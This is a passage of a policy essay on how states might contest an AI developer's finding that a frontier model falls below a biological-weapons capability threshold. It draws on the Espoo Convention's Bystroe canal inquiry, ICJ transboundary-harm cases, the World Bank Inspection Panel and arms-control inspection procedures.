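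Article 3(7) lets a neighbor contest that judgment. A state that was not notified of a listed project, but thinks the project would harm it, can demand enough information to discuss the matter. If the two governments still disagree, either can send the question to an inquiry commission, unless they agree on another method. The other government cannot refuse, because it consented when it joined the treaty.

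The commission decides whether significant cross-border harm is likely. This is merits review, because the experts form their own view of the science rather than asking whether the other government followed its procedures or reasoned sensibly.

Under Appendix IV, each side appoints one scientific or technical expert to the commission, and the two experts choose a president who has no ties to either country and no previous involvement in the matter. If one side fails to appoint anyone, UNECE's executive secretary eventually does so, and a government that stays away cannot stop the proceedings. The two sides normally split the costs equally. The final opinion follows the majority and includes any dissent. A third state with a factual interest may intervene if the commission agrees. Pakistan might want a similar provision in a dispute over a model that its hospitals use.

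The commission has two months to give its opinion and can extend that by up to two more. The slowest permitted route for appointing members takes about six months, so the whole process should last no more than about ten months.

Under the treaty, the commission's role is to "advise," and its answer has limited legal effect. If the answer is yes, the government must notify and consult. It must take due account of what it hears, but it may still go ahead with the project. That probably helps explain why so many states accepted merits review by people they do not control. States also accepted a similar procedure in the *Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents*, for disputes over whether an activity is hazardous.

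### The Bystroe Canal

Only one inquiry has been completed, and it concerned the Danube Delta, which Romania shares with Ukraine and Moldova. After the Soviet Union broke up, sediment filled the channels that Ukrainian ships had used, and the two remaining routes to the Black Sea ran through Romania. Ukraine decided to deepen a channel of its own, the Bystroe. Romania feared for the delta's wetlands and also had an economic interest. Affected states will often have mixed motives for a complaint, which is a good reason to have experts answer the factual question.

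Ukraine approved the first phase of the canal in April 2004 and started work in May. It had told Romania about the canal but, as it later explained, saw no need to follow the Convention in detail because it did not think significant cross-border harm was likely. UNECE's *Report of the Meeting of the Parties to the Convention* (2008) records that Romania complained on May 26 to the Implementation Committee, a group of member states that reviews compliance with the treaty. On August 19, Romania also asked for an inquiry commission. The committee's rules barred it from considering a matter that was before an inquiry, so the compliance complaint had to wait until the scientists finished the inquiry.

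UNECE's *Report of the Eighth Meeting* (2005) notes that by late April 2005, eight months after Romania's request, the scientific inquiry had stopped because Ukraine had not paid its share. Romania asked the commission to begin with the Romanian contribution alone, but officials doubted that this was practical. Ukraine's cabinet had by then approved the payment, and the officials praised both countries' attitude, so the delay may have been ordinary bureaucratic slowness. Still, a rule that splits the cost equally makes it easy for a government to delay an inquiry deliberately by withholding its share.

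The commission delivered its opinion on July 10, 2006, nearly 23 months after the request. Its members, including one Ukrainian, concluded unanimously that the canal was likely to have a significant adverse impact across the border, and that the planned second phase could be worse in some respects. Because the Ukrainian member agreed, Ukraine could not attribute the opinion to a hostile majority.

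It foresaw that dredging would alter water levels along the Bystroe branch and so destroy floodplain habitats where fish spawned and birds nested, according to *Finding a common ground for international cooperation* (2008), an article from ICPDR, the international commission that protects the Danube. A US embassy cable from July 2006, which Scoop republished, also mentioned muddier water where Ukraine dumped the dredged material in the Black Sea, and harm to fish from suspended sediment downstream.

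The commission drew on work by outside specialists and its members' own expertise. Its president, Joost Terwindt, described the methods to member governments in May 2007. According to UNECE's *Report of the Working Group on Environmental Impact Assessment* (2007), he distinguished evaluating physical effects from evaluating effects on living things, and said that expert judgment can lead to an acceptable evaluation. The evidence on CB-2 also depends heavily on expert judgment, and the Bystroe inquiry suggests that a small panel with members from both sides can agree on such evidence.

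Ukraine responded that it was studying the opinion further. Romania sent five notes asking to take part in the environmental assessment. Work on the canal had stopped in June 2005, but on November 4, 2006, a dredger returned to clear stretches that had silted up, according to ICPDR's *Work resumes on Bystroe Canal* (2006). Ukraine had also given environmental approval to the second phase, based on documents that denied any significant impact across the border. It formally notified Romania only in April 2007, nine months after the opinion, and celebrated the canal's official opening on May 2. Later that month it promised to follow the commission's advice on working with Romania. On December 28 it made the final decision to build the second phase, while the Implementation Committee was still completing its findings on the assumption that Ukraine had not yet decided.

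In May 2008 the treaty's member states declared Ukraine in breach of five articles. They threatened a formal caution from October 31 unless it stopped work, repealed the decision and took steps to comply. They met in Bucharest with a Romanian minister in the chair, so the Ukrainian delegation probably did not see the setting as neutral. Ukraine promised to repeal the decision, but the Romanian foreign ministry reported that dredging and construction resumed the same day, according to another embassy cable, republished as Scoop's *Bystroe Canal Hopes Sinking Despite International Support*. The caution took effect and was still in force in 2021, as *International Courts versus Compliance Mechanisms* recounts, although Ukraine had by then passed a law on environmental assessment and begun planning measures to compensate for the damage.

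The member states also tried to repair the procedure by agreeing that the two-month limit starts once all the commission's members are in place, and that the treaty's trust fund may advance up to $20,000 to start an inquiry. An earlier draft would have let the two governments agree to extend the time limit, but the working group removed that provision in November 2007, according to a second UNECE *Report of the Working Group on Environmental Impact Assessment* (2007).

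The Implementation Committee's treatment of the first phase is the most instructive part of the case for AI. The committee said that an inquiry opinion takes effect at once and that no party can challenge it, so Ukraine had no right to spend months "studying" it. But the opinion did not apply retroactively. Ukraine had assumed that significant harm was unlikely when it approved the first phase, so the committee declined to find that it had clearly broken the treaty by doing so.

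Compliance review alone would therefore have found no breach in Ukraine's original approval, because Ukraine's duties to notify and consult depended on a finding of likely harm, and it had made no such finding. Similarly, a developer that wrongly concludes its model is below CB-2 can omit the CB-2 safeguards and still comply with its own policy. Only a reviewer with the power to question the finding itself can address that mistake.

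The committee also interpreted the duty to notify very broadly. It said that even a low likelihood of significant harm should trigger notification, so a state must notify its neighbors unless it can exclude such harm. Under that interpretation, Ukraine needed good grounds for ruling out harm rather than a mere assumption.

### The general duty to prevent harm across borders

Romania could demand an inquiry because Ukraine had joined the Espoo Convention. An affected state with a complaint about an American or Chinese model would have to fall back on the general duty of states to prevent significant harm across their borders. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, recognized this duty as part of international law in 1996. UNECE's Implementation Committee cited that passage against Ukraine. The duty requires a host state to exercise due diligence,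 roughly the care that a competent government would take given the risk, but not to guarantee that no harm will occur.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote a procedure for such cases in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. Governments never turned the articles into a treaty, so they are not binding in themselves, though parts reflect existing law. They expressly cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm, which fits the worry about engineered pathogens.

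Article 11 covers a state that has received no warning. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that an activity elsewhere may put it at risk of significant harm, it can ask the host state for notification and must document its reasons. A host state that sees no need to notify must say so within a reasonable time and document its own reasons. If the complaining state is still unsatisfied, the two must promptly consult. During the consultations, the complaining state can ask for feasible measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, a temporary suspension of the activity.

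Affected states cannot currently insist on even a documented answer to a documented complaint. Such an answer would offer them less than any of the reviews described above, but a host state could give one without conceding that anyone else may judge its companies' models.

Under Article 19, if the two governments cannot agree within six months on how to settle their dispute, either can require a fact-finding commission with one member from each side and a neutral chair. Both governments must consider its report in good faith. This procedure is close to the Espoo model but has an even weaker legal effect.

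Courts are less predictable in how they handle scientific questions. In the 1990s Hungary and Slovakia brought the ICJ a dispute over dams on the Danube, along with extensive scientific material about the likely ecological damage. In its 1997 judgment the Court said it did not need to determine whose view was scientifically better founded, and told the two governments to negotiate. According to *International Courts versus Compliance Mechanisms*, they were still negotiating nearly a quarter of a century later.

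The Court was more willing to look at the evidence in December 2015, when it decided two joined cases about the San Juan River on the border between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. Costa Rica objected to Nicaragua's dredging of the river, and Nicaragua to a road that Costa Rica was building along the bank. In both cases, the judges said that before starting an activity that could damage a neighbor's environment, a state must find out whether there is a risk of significant harm. If there is, it must carry out a full impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, it must notify and consult the neighbor where necessary to work out how to prevent the harm.

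The Court concluded from the expert evidence that Nicaragua's dredging posed no risk of significant harm, so Nicaragua had not needed to do an assessment. Costa Rica's road did pose such a risk, the Court found, given the project's size, nature and setting, and Costa Rica had no evidence that it had made even a preliminary assessment. Costa Rica had therefore broken its duty to assess, even though Nicaragua failed to prove that the road had caused significant harm.

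This helps an affected state in two ways. The judges did not take either government's word that there was no risk. And a state can breach the duty to assess even if no harm follows, which matters to a government complaining about an epidemic that may never occur. On this point, however, Nicaragua got only a declaration that Costa Rica had acted wrongly.

In July 2025 the ICJ gave an advisory opinion on climate change that explained due diligence in more detail. The Court called the standard stringent. It said that states must regulate private companies within their jurisdiction, take account of the available science, assess risks, and act with precaution where the science is uncertain. It added that more can be expected of states with greater means. It also applied the duty to harm that accumulates from many sources and affects the whole planet.

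The advisory opinion is not binding. It concerned the environment and rested on decades of broadly agreed science, which AI lacks. But its reasoning suggests that an affected state could direct its complaint at the host state as well as the company. The US government would then have to explain how its voluntary testing system amounts to due diligence.

### From a canal to a model

Unlike a dredger, which damages a wetland directly, Mythos 5.2 would contribute to an epidemic only if somebody decided to make a pathogen, obtained the materials and succeeded. A commission that asked whether harm was "likely" would therefore have to forecast crimes by unknown people, and it could honestly answer "no" for a model that would be extremely dangerous if misused.

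International law can, within limits, hold a state responsible for harm that someone else causes. In 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships. The judges never established who had laid the mines, but concluded that Albania must have known about them and should have warned passing ships. A below-threshold finding gives a host state grounds to say it did not know the model was dangerous. An affected state may therefore have reason to file a well-documented complaint even if it expects to lose, because the host state would then find it harder to claim it did not know.

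Location is another difficulty. The Espoo definition covers only effects with a physical origin in another member state, and it excludes effects "exclusively of a global nature." A model's developer may be in San Francisco, its servers in several countries and its user anywhere. Romania could name the wetlands at risk and study the birds and fish on its own side of the border, whereas New Zealand could say only that an epidemic would threaten it along with everyone else. The 2001 articles do not require a shared border, but they too cover only harm caused through an activity's physical consequences, and lawyers could dispute whether an epidemic is a physical consequence of releasing software.

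Both difficulties come from trying to predict harm, so an AI reviewer would probably do better to ask whether the model can do what CB-2 describes. This would leave Anthropic's threat model unexamined, which is a real loss, but the experts could test for capability.

The question could also borrow the Implementation Committee's wording and ask whether the evidence excludes the possibility that the model has reached the threshold. Anthropic applied a similar test to its own Claude Opus 4. For a close call such as Mythos 5.1, a reviewer might well answer that the evidence did not exclude it. The test would also flag many safe models. A host state could probably tolerate these false positives only if, as under the Espoo Convention, the answer led to disclosure and consultation and did not by itself take the model off the market.

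Ukraine's advance consent is the hardest thing to reproduce. An Espoo inquiry covers a fixed list of activities, from nuclear power stations to large pig farms, and frontier models are not on it. The United States signed the Espoo Convention but never ratified it, and China is not a party. Neither country accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction.

A state can still agree to a procedure for a single project. In 2007 Russia, which had signed the Espoo Convention but not ratified it, agreed to act as the treaty's "Party of origin" for a planned gas pipeline to Germany, as far as it thought its own laws allowed. UNECE's working group welcomed the decision. Russia presumably agreed because the pipeline had to pass through waters where other countries had a say. Norway and Malawi have no comparable leverage over an American developer, but the European Union does, because it can bar a model from its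 market.

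## Deciding which complaints are admitted and investigated

Any member of the Espoo Convention can demand an inquiry without permission, yet only one has been completed. Complainants to the World Bank's Inspection Panel must meet a long list of conditions, and the Panel cannot investigate until the Bank's board agrees, but it had received 186 complaints by May 2026. A procedure for AI would need a similar filter, because host states would probably not open their companies' records for every objection and a small staff of reviewers could not investigate them all.

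### From the Narmada dam to the Inspection Panel

In the 1980s the World Bank lent India money for Sardar Sarovar, a dam and irrigation scheme on the Narmada River. The people it would displace organized a protest movement, the Narmada Bachao Andolan, which drew support abroad. According to an anniversary history by the Inspection Panel (2018), the Bank's president, Barber Conable, appointed Bradford Morse in 1991 to lead an independent review. Morse's 1992 report found that the Bank had not followed its own policies on resettlement and the environment. The same year an internal study of the Bank's loans, the Wapenhans report, described an "approval culture." AI developers have a similar problem, since the company that judges whether a model is dangerous also wants to sell it.

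The World Bank's Executive Directors, who represent member governments, created the Panel by resolution on September 22, 1993 (World Bank, 1993). No other international lender then had a similar body. The first complaint, in 1994, was about another dam, Arun III in Nepal.

The Panel's compliance reviews cover only the Bank's management and staff, and it does not judge the borrowing government.

### How a case proceeds

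The World Bank (2025) adopted the resolution containing the Inspection Panel's current rules on March 7, 2025, and kept much of the 1993 wording. Complainants begin a case with a written request describing the facts, the harm they have suffered or expect, and their efforts to raise the matter with management. The Panel registers the request after a first check if it appears to qualify, as the Inspection Panel's *Panel Process* page explains. Management then has 21 business days to provide evidence that it has complied with the Bank's policies or intends to. The Panel has another 21 business days to decide whether the request is eligible and to recommend for or against an investigation, and it may visit the country before doing so.

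The recommendation goes to the Executive Directors. If the Panel recommends an investigation, the Directors must authorize it without judging the merits, and they may discuss only six technical criteria. A separate Dispute Resolution Service then offers mediation to the complainants and the borrowing government. Mediation can last a year, or eighteen months if both sides agree, and a signed agreement closes the case. If either side declines or the talks fail, the Panel investigates.

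The investigators can question any staff who may have information and can see all relevant records, but they need the borrowing country's consent to work there. Their report covers whether the Bank seriously breached its policies and whether the breach caused harm, compared with what would have happened without the project. After signing a confidentiality agreement, the complainants can read the full report in a Bank office on two consecutive working days, but they may not copy it. The Bank publishes the report within two weeks after the Board considers it.

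Management has six weeks to respond to the findings with an action plan, and it must consult the affected people while preparing it. The Panel may tell the Board whether management consulted them properly, but the Board may not ask the Panel whether the plan would repair the harm. Management then carries out the plan and monitors its own progress. It has reported to the Board twice a year since April 2016, most recently in the World Bank's *Overview of Status of Implementation of Ongoing Management Action Plans* (2025). The Board can also decide, case by case, to have the Panel or the Bank's internal auditors verify that management did what it promised.

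Under the procedure, the Panel cannot stop a loan or award compensation. Its influence depends on what the Board and management do with its findings.

### Who may file and what they must show

The six technical criteria are as follows:

- The complainants are two or more people with common interests or concerns, and they are in the borrower's territory.
- They assert, at least in substance, that the Bank seriously violated its own operational policies and procedures, and that the violation has materially harmed them or is likely to.
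- They assert that they have brought the matter to management's attention and that, in their view, management has not adequately shown that it followed the policies or is taking steps to follow them.
- The matter does not concern procurement.
- If the Board approved the project on or after September 8, 2020, fifteen months have not yet passed since the loan closed. If the project is older, the loan is still open and the Bank has paid out less than 95% of it.
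- The Panel has not already made a recommendation on the subject, unless the complainants assert that there is evidence, or a circumstance, that nobody knew of at the time.

A local representative can file on the complainants' behalf. A foreign one can do so only if the complainants say they have no suitable representative at home and the Board agrees. The Panel also cannot hear complaints about things that are purely the borrower's responsibility, and guidance notes do not count as policies that the Bank can violate.

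The complainants have to assert a violation, not prove it. This is sensible because most of the evidence is in the Bank's files.

A government cannot file as an affected party, but it has a voice on the Board, usually through a director it shares with several other countries. Since 1993 the rules have allowed an Executive Director to ask for an investigation "in special cases of serious alleged violations." Management must have had a chance to deal with the matter first, and the exclusions still apply. On the wording, though, the director does not have to show that anyone in particular has suffered harm. (The Board as a whole can order an investigation at any time.)

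This clause is the closest the Panel's procedure comes to a complaint by a state. The resolution bases it on the directors' responsibility for ensuring that the Bank follows its policies. An affected state could complain about an AI developer on a similar basis if it belonged to an institution with common testing rules, though no such institution exists yet. As a member, it would not have to prove that it was more exposed to a pathogen than anyone else.

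### A road in Uganda and a dam in Tajikistan

Daniel Bradlow and David Hunter, two legal academics who helped set up the Panel, reviewed its record in Inter Press Service's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026). The 186 complaints, roughly six a year, concerned projects in 56 countries, and 52 of them came from Africa. In fiscal year 2025 the Panel processed eight new requests and registered six, according to the Inspection Panel's *News & Visuals* page. The Board often follows the Panel's advice. In April 2026 it approved an investigation of a cyclone recovery project in Mozambique and accepted a recommendation not to investigate an emissions project in Indonesia, according to the Panel's *News* page.

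Bradlow and Hunter count a Ugandan complaint as a success. It concerned a road project's risks to women and children, including sexual abuse of girls by construction workers. The Bank canceled its funding for the road in December 2015, before the Panel had reported, and later changed how it handles the risk of sexual violence on other projects it finances.

The Rogun case had the opposite outcome, and its circumstances are much closer to those of an affected state. Tajikistan is building the Rogun hydropower dam on a tributary of the Amu Darya, which flows on through Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. The Bank approved a $350 million grant for the dam in December 2024. Two months later, the Panel received a complaint from two people, one in each downstream country, who said that the dam would worsen water shortages and that nobody had properly consulted the people living there. They asked the Panel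 to keep their names confidential because they feared retaliation, and a Kazakh environmental group, Rivers without Boundaries, filed the complaint for them.

The criterion about the borrower's territory was an obvious obstacle. In its report of June 26, the Inspection Panel (2025) reasoned that the deciding factor was where the harm would occur, even if that was outside the borrowing country. It cited earlier cross-border cases, including the Yacyretá dam in Argentina and the West African Gas Pipeline. In 2010, it had also accepted two complainants from Uzbekistan as eligible in a complaint about Rogun itself, but it did not recommend an investigation because the Bank was paying only for studies. This time it recommended one, although management had argued that the environmental assessments were nearly finished and that Tajikistan was legally bound to respect existing water-sharing agreements.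 The Panel replied that it could not tell whether this was enough without a closer look.

On November 11, 2025, the Board concluded that the request failed the territory criterion because the complainants were not in an eligible country, and the Inspection Panel closed the case. The complainants had waited more than eight months for the decision. Environmental groups told The Times of Central Asia that the Board's reasoning would let it ignore cross-border harm.

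The plain wording of the criterion supported the Board's reading, and the resolution gives the Board final authority to interpret it. But the Board had accepted similar complainants before. Despite the rule against discussing the merits, it could still stop the investigation by reading one technical criterion more strictly than the Panel did.

Affected states are by definition outside the host state's territory, so an AI procedure that copied the Bank's rule, as the Board now interprets it, would admit none of their complaints.

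### The task force's criticisms

In September 2025 the boards of the World Bank Group (the World Bank and its private-sector arms) hired two outside experts, David Fairman and Charles Di Leva, to advise on merging the Group's complaint bodies. Their draft report, *Task Force on Integration of the World Bank Group Independent Accountability Mechanisms* (March 25, 2026), called the investigations of the World Bank's Inspection Panel highly professional and found no crisis. It also found that the Panel's rules, many of which date from 1993, had fallen behind those of similar bodies. The comparison included the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), which hears complaints about the Group's private-sector projects, and the complaint bodies of four regional development banks.

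| Complaint body | Must complainants approach management first? | Must the board approve an investigation? | Can it recommend remedies? | Can it monitor remedies without special permission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank Inspection Panel | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| CAO | No, but it asks why not | No | Yes | Yes |
| Asian Development Bank | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inter-American Development Bank | No, but they must explain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
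| European Bank for Reconstruction and Development | No, but they must explain | No | Yes | Yes |
| African Development Bank | No, but they must explain | No | Yes | Yes |

The Panel defended its strict admission rules to the task force by arguing that it is a mechanism of "last resort" and that complainants should try other routes first. It said that relaxing the requirement to go to management could flood it with cases that the Bank's Grievance Redress Service now handles. Management runs that service, which processes hundreds of complaints a year.

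The World Bank Group task force disagreed. Complainants can already leave the earlier channels whenever they like, so the Panel is not really a last resort even under its own rules, and most comparable bodies no longer see themselves as one. The heavy use of the grievance service also suggested to the task force that people are willing to deal with management rather than waiting for a chance to avoid it. It recommended that complainants should have to allege environmental or social harm from an active project, but not a breach of Bank policy. They should also have to try in good faith to resolve the problem with management or explain why they had not, for instance because they feared retaliation.

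The task force conceded that the number of eligible complaints might rise somewhat. The CAO, which is easier to access, offers a rough guide to the work and money a looser filter requires. It had 46 open cases in fiscal year 2026, compared with 14 for the Panel and the Dispute Resolution Service together, and a budget about one and a half times theirs. The cases are not strictly comparable, since private companies and governments cause different kinds of problems and the CAO was only monitoring 18 of its cases. Still, the CAO seems to have handled its caseload, apart from a backlog that built up during the pandemic.

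Better access does not guarantee a better result. One complainant whose case the Panel had investigated told the task force that the action plan left out what mattered most to the community. Bradlow and Hunter mention that the Group ignored a CAO finding against its lending to an Indian coal plant.

### The merger and the argument over independence

On June 8, 2026, the boards approved merging the Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and the CAO into one body under a Director General. The World Bank (2026) announced the next day that the new body would be independent of management and report directly to the boards. The boards would write its policy later, on the principle of "non-regression," meaning that existing protections should not weaken. Until then, the existing bodies continue under their current rules. The Bank began recruiting the Director General on August 3.

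Critics objected to both the plan and the way the boards adopted it. In the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), Dustin Schäfer of the German environmental group Urgewald complained that the boards released the task force's final report only after voting, so outside groups could not check what had changed since the draft. Bradlow worried that the decision left unclear whether a truly independent unit would still carry out investigations. More than 50 civil society groups asked to help choose the new head, as the CAO's policy has long provided for and the task force had recommended.

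Part of this is a disagreement about whether one person or three should be in charge. Bradlow and Hunter prefer a panel of three because its members can support each other against pressure from management, and because a consensus among people of different backgrounds makes a report more credible. The task force replied that it had found no evidence that the CAO's single head was less independent or produced worse reports. It also argued that a single head provides more continuity. The CAO has had three heads since 1999, while the Panel, which elects a new chair every year, has had fifteen since 1993.

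Neither side has much evidence beyond experience and anecdote. An institution with a single head may work well until someone appoints the wrong person, and three good CAO heads are too few to rule that out.

### Which states could complain about an AI finding

The Panel requires at least two complainants, partly to keep out purely personal grievances. A government already speaks for a whole population, so the reason to require several governments would instead be to make it harder for a rival power to complain through a friendly state. China could not complain about Claude as an affected state, because it hosts frontier developers, but it could encourage an ally to complain.

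A joint complaint would also give some protection to small states that fear retaliation because they rely on American aid or their hospitals run on the developer's models. But if several states had to file together, a state with good evidence could spend months looking for partners, and the host state would have time to talk those partners out of joining. It would probably be better to let one state file and allow others to join or oppose the complaint. A regional body such as the African Union could also file for its members, which would help those without their own evaluators.

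If standing depends on where the harm could fall, as the Panel argued in the Rogun case, nearly every state would have standing to challenge a finding about biological weapons. That seems right, but standing would then exclude almost no states, and the other conditions would have to screen complaints.

Mediation needs more care when the complainants are states than when they are villagers. At the World Bank, a signed agreement ends the case. An AI developer might settle with Malawi by offering cheap access to its models, but if the developer's finding was wrong, the model would still endanger everyone else. One state's settlement should therefore not prevent another from pursuing the same complaint.

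Reviewers could also start some cases themselves. The CAO may do this when it has concerns about severe harm, reprisals or a systemic problem. It has opened only eight such cases since 2008, about 6% of its compliance cases, but one led to an important investigation of sexual abuse at a chain of private schools in Kenya. For AI, this power would be most useful when outside scientists have found a flaw in a test but no government wants to confront Washington about it.

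### Evidence at filing and contact with the developer

An affected state would have less evidence when it filed a complaint than a villager who can see the bulldozers. In August 2026, for example, only Anthropic and its reviewer had seen the report containing the figures that cast doubt on the company's finding about AI research. Requiring proof at filing would therefore block almost every complaint, including well-founded ones.

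A complaint should at least identify the finding and the step in it that the state doubts, and give a reason that an independent expert would find plausible. The reason might be an outside review, a test by the state's own scientists, or a change in the wording of a threshold just before the developer applied it. A complaint that Anthropic reworded CB-2 shortly before placing Mythos 5 below it would meet this standard, but a general complaint that AI companies cannot be trusted would not. The task force thought that an allegation of harm alone was enough for World Bank projects, but it would be too little here because any state can truthfully say that an epidemic would hurt it.

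The Panel already does roughly this, judging each claim in a complaint separately. In the Rogun case, it found a plausible link between the dam and the alleged water shortages, but none between the dam and the complainants' worries about the price and reliability of electricity, so it set those worries aside. An AI reviewer could similarly admit an objection to a virology test and reject a vaguer objection in the same complaint.

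The allegations a state must make should also match what the reviewer is allowed to decide. In a compliance review, it makes sense to require the state to identify which rule the developer broke. If the reviewer can examine whether the evidence supports the finding, that requirement would exclude cases in which the developer fully complied with weak rules.

The ban on repeat complaints needs adapting because developers release new models quickly. The Panel accepted a second complaint about Rogun fifteen years after the first, partly because the Bank was by then financing different projects. Anthropic made separate findings about Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about six months. A state would have to start again with every release if each counted as a new matter, but if none did, a state that lost over Mythos 5 could never question its stronger successors. A reviewer could let a state extend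 an open complaint to the next model when the developer relies on the same tests or reasoning, and require new evidence only for a second complaint about the same model.

In most cases, states should have to write to the developer first. The company knows what it tested and may clear up a misunderstanding in a week or agree to run another test. Its answer would also give the reviewer something specific to examine. The Panel's concern about a flood of complaints is weaker here, because there are fewer than 200 states and most will never file. But a developer has little reason to hurry once its model is on sale. The European and African development banks use a helpful compromise, under which reviewers may suspend a case and refer it to management for 45 days if the complainants have not approached management and cannot explain why. Under a similar rule, a state that had already written and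 received only a form letter could go straight to the reviewer.

### Who can block an investigation

At the World Bank, the Executive Directors can block an investigation, and they answer to the governments that own the Bank and borrow from it. The equivalent body for AI would probably be a council of member states in which the United States and China had considerable influence. Each would be tempted to protect its own companies, and they might well protect each other's.

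A list of technical criteria would not prevent this if the council also made the final decision on what they meant. Either the reviewer should interpret the criteria, or the council should have to follow its earlier interpretations until it formally changes the rules for future cases. The second option would have let the Rogun investigation go ahead while leaving the Board free to exclude foreign complainants in later cases.

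The strongest safeguard is to let the reviewer decide and only inform the council, as the CAO does. Host states would object that unelected experts could then inspect a powerful company's files on thin evidence. As a compromise, the investigation could start unless a large majority of the council voted to stop it, with the host state abstaining. Some arms control treaties have a similar rule for inspections. The developer should have no vote, but it should be able to argue that the complaint is ineligible, as the Bank's management can.

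The 1993 design gave management and the Board several points at which to slow or stop a case, presumably because nobody would have accepted the Panel otherwise. A host state may demand similar powers. If so, it would be better to limit complaints to a narrower list of dangers, such as biological weapons alone, than to let the state reject individual complaints. A narrow list applies equally to every complainant, and everybody can see in advance what it excludes.

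### Who appoints the reviewers

The Panel's three members come from different countries and serve a single five-year term, so they cannot seek reappointment. Anyone who has worked for the World Bank Group must wait two years before joining, and members may never work for the Group afterward. Only the Board can remove them, and only for cause. Two other features make the Panel less independent. The Bank's president nominates the members for the Board to appoint, and also heads the management that the Panel investigates. The Panel must also seek advice from the Bank's own lawyers on the Bank's rights and obligations in a case.

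For AI, the obvious change is to keep developers and their host states from controlling nominations. The Espoo method, in which each side picks one expert and the two choose a president, is fair to both sides but creates a new commission for every dispute. Admission decisions need some consistency, so a small standing panel would suit them better. Affected states as a group could nominate one member and host states another, and those two could choose the chair. The panel could appoint specialists for each investigation.

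The lifetime employment ban would be hard to copy in full. People who know how to draw dangerous abilities out of a frontier model mostly work for the developers, hope to, or depend on them for access, so many of the best candidates would refuse the job under a lifetime ban. The three standing members could accept one, since they would need judgment and a general scientific education more than current laboratory skills. The specialists they hired could face a shorter ban and a duty to disclose any shares, contracts or job offers.

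Funding also affects a panel's independence. The Inspection Panel gets its budget, $5.36 million in fiscal year 2026, from the Bank, which it investigates. The resolution requires the Bank to provide enough for the Panel to do its work. Ukraine's late payment held up the Bystroe inquiry for months. An AI panel that had to collect fees from the developer or the complaining state in each case would risk the same delay, and many of the states that might need to complain could not afford to. Regular contributions from all member states, set several years ahead, would be safer.

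## Getting access to the model and the test records

Without access to the model or the developer's records, a reviewer that has admitted a complaint can only check the published account. It might notice that a conclusion goes further than the reported results, but it could not find out what the developer left out. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings.

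Norway could buy access to Fable, but testing the version on sale wouldn't be enough to check the CB-2 finding. That version has safeguards on, and the finding is about what the model can do without them.

Arms control has the longest record of getting inspectors into places that governments would rather keep closed. Its treaties differ a good deal in who can start or stop an inspection.

### Three rules for starting an inspection

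The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives the accuser the most power. Its *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. Members should first try to settle their doubts by questioning the other government, which must answer within ten days, but they may skip that step. The request must describe the suspected breach and the information behind it. It goes to the treaty's Director-General, who checks that it is complete and starts preparing the inspection, and to an Executive Council of 41 member states. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all Council members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision.

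Inspectors may then spend days negotiating the site's boundaries with the government. The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* requires the government to let them in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, and the inspection can last another 84 hours. The slowest case in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006), a US government guide, therefore ends 192 hours, or eight days, after they arrive.

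Under an arrangement called managed access, the government may limit what inspectors see. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether certain listed substances are present. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings to enter. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion.

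The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (1996) allows an inspection only if at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council vote in favor. The treaty has never entered into force, because the United States, China and several other countries that must ratify it have not done so. A state that suspects a nuclear explosion must base its request for an inspection on data from the treaty's monitoring stations, its own technical intelligence, or both. The accused government has 72 hours to explain, and the Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. The inspectors arrive within six days of the request and start with the least intrusive methods. They send the Council a progress report within 25 days and continue unless a majority of its members votes to stop them, but they need a majority in favor to drill for evidence.

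The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Its officials routinely visit declared sites. If they consider a government's information inadequate, they can ask for a "special inspection," which may include other sites, but other governments cannot demand one. The officials must consult the inspected government and normally need its agreement to visit an additional site. However, the IAEA's model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), lets the agency's Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states, decide that an action is essential and urgent. The government must then comply without delay, even if it has started a formal dispute.

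| | Chemical weapons: challenge inspection | Nuclear test ban: on-site inspection | IAEA: special inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Any member state | Any member state | IAEA officials |
| Vote | Three-quarters of the Council can stop it | 30 of 51 Council members must approve it | Board majority, if the government refuses |
| Time for the vote | 12 hours | 96 hours | No fixed limit |
| Minimum notice before inspectors arrive | 12 hours | 24 hours | No fixed period; consultation first |
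| Maximum length | 84 hours, unless the government agrees to more | 60 days, plus up to 70 if the Council agrees | No fixed limit |
| Penalty for abusive requests | Accuser may have to pay costs | Accuser may have to pay costs, or lose its right to request inspections or its right to sit on the Council | Not applicable |

Many governments would abstain rather than take sides between a small state and the United States. An abstention helps the inspection go ahead under the chemical weapons rule, but has the same effect as a vote against it under the test ban rule. For a complaint about an American or Chinese model, this difference probably matters more than the exact size of the majority required.

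The test ban treaty partly makes up for its harder vote by giving all members the same monitoring data, raw and processed, so seismologists in Malawi could examine the same tremor as American ones. No instrument can detect from another country that an AI model has a dangerous ability. An AI procedure that required both strong evidence and a vote in favor would therefore probably produce no inspections.

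### A right that nobody has used

No state appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty, though members have often accused each other of breaking it. Cuba, for example, accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay. In October 2021, 45 countries used the treaty's question procedure to ask Russia about the poisoning of Alexei Navalny, an opposition leader. Russia answered with questions of its own, and no country went on to request an inspection.

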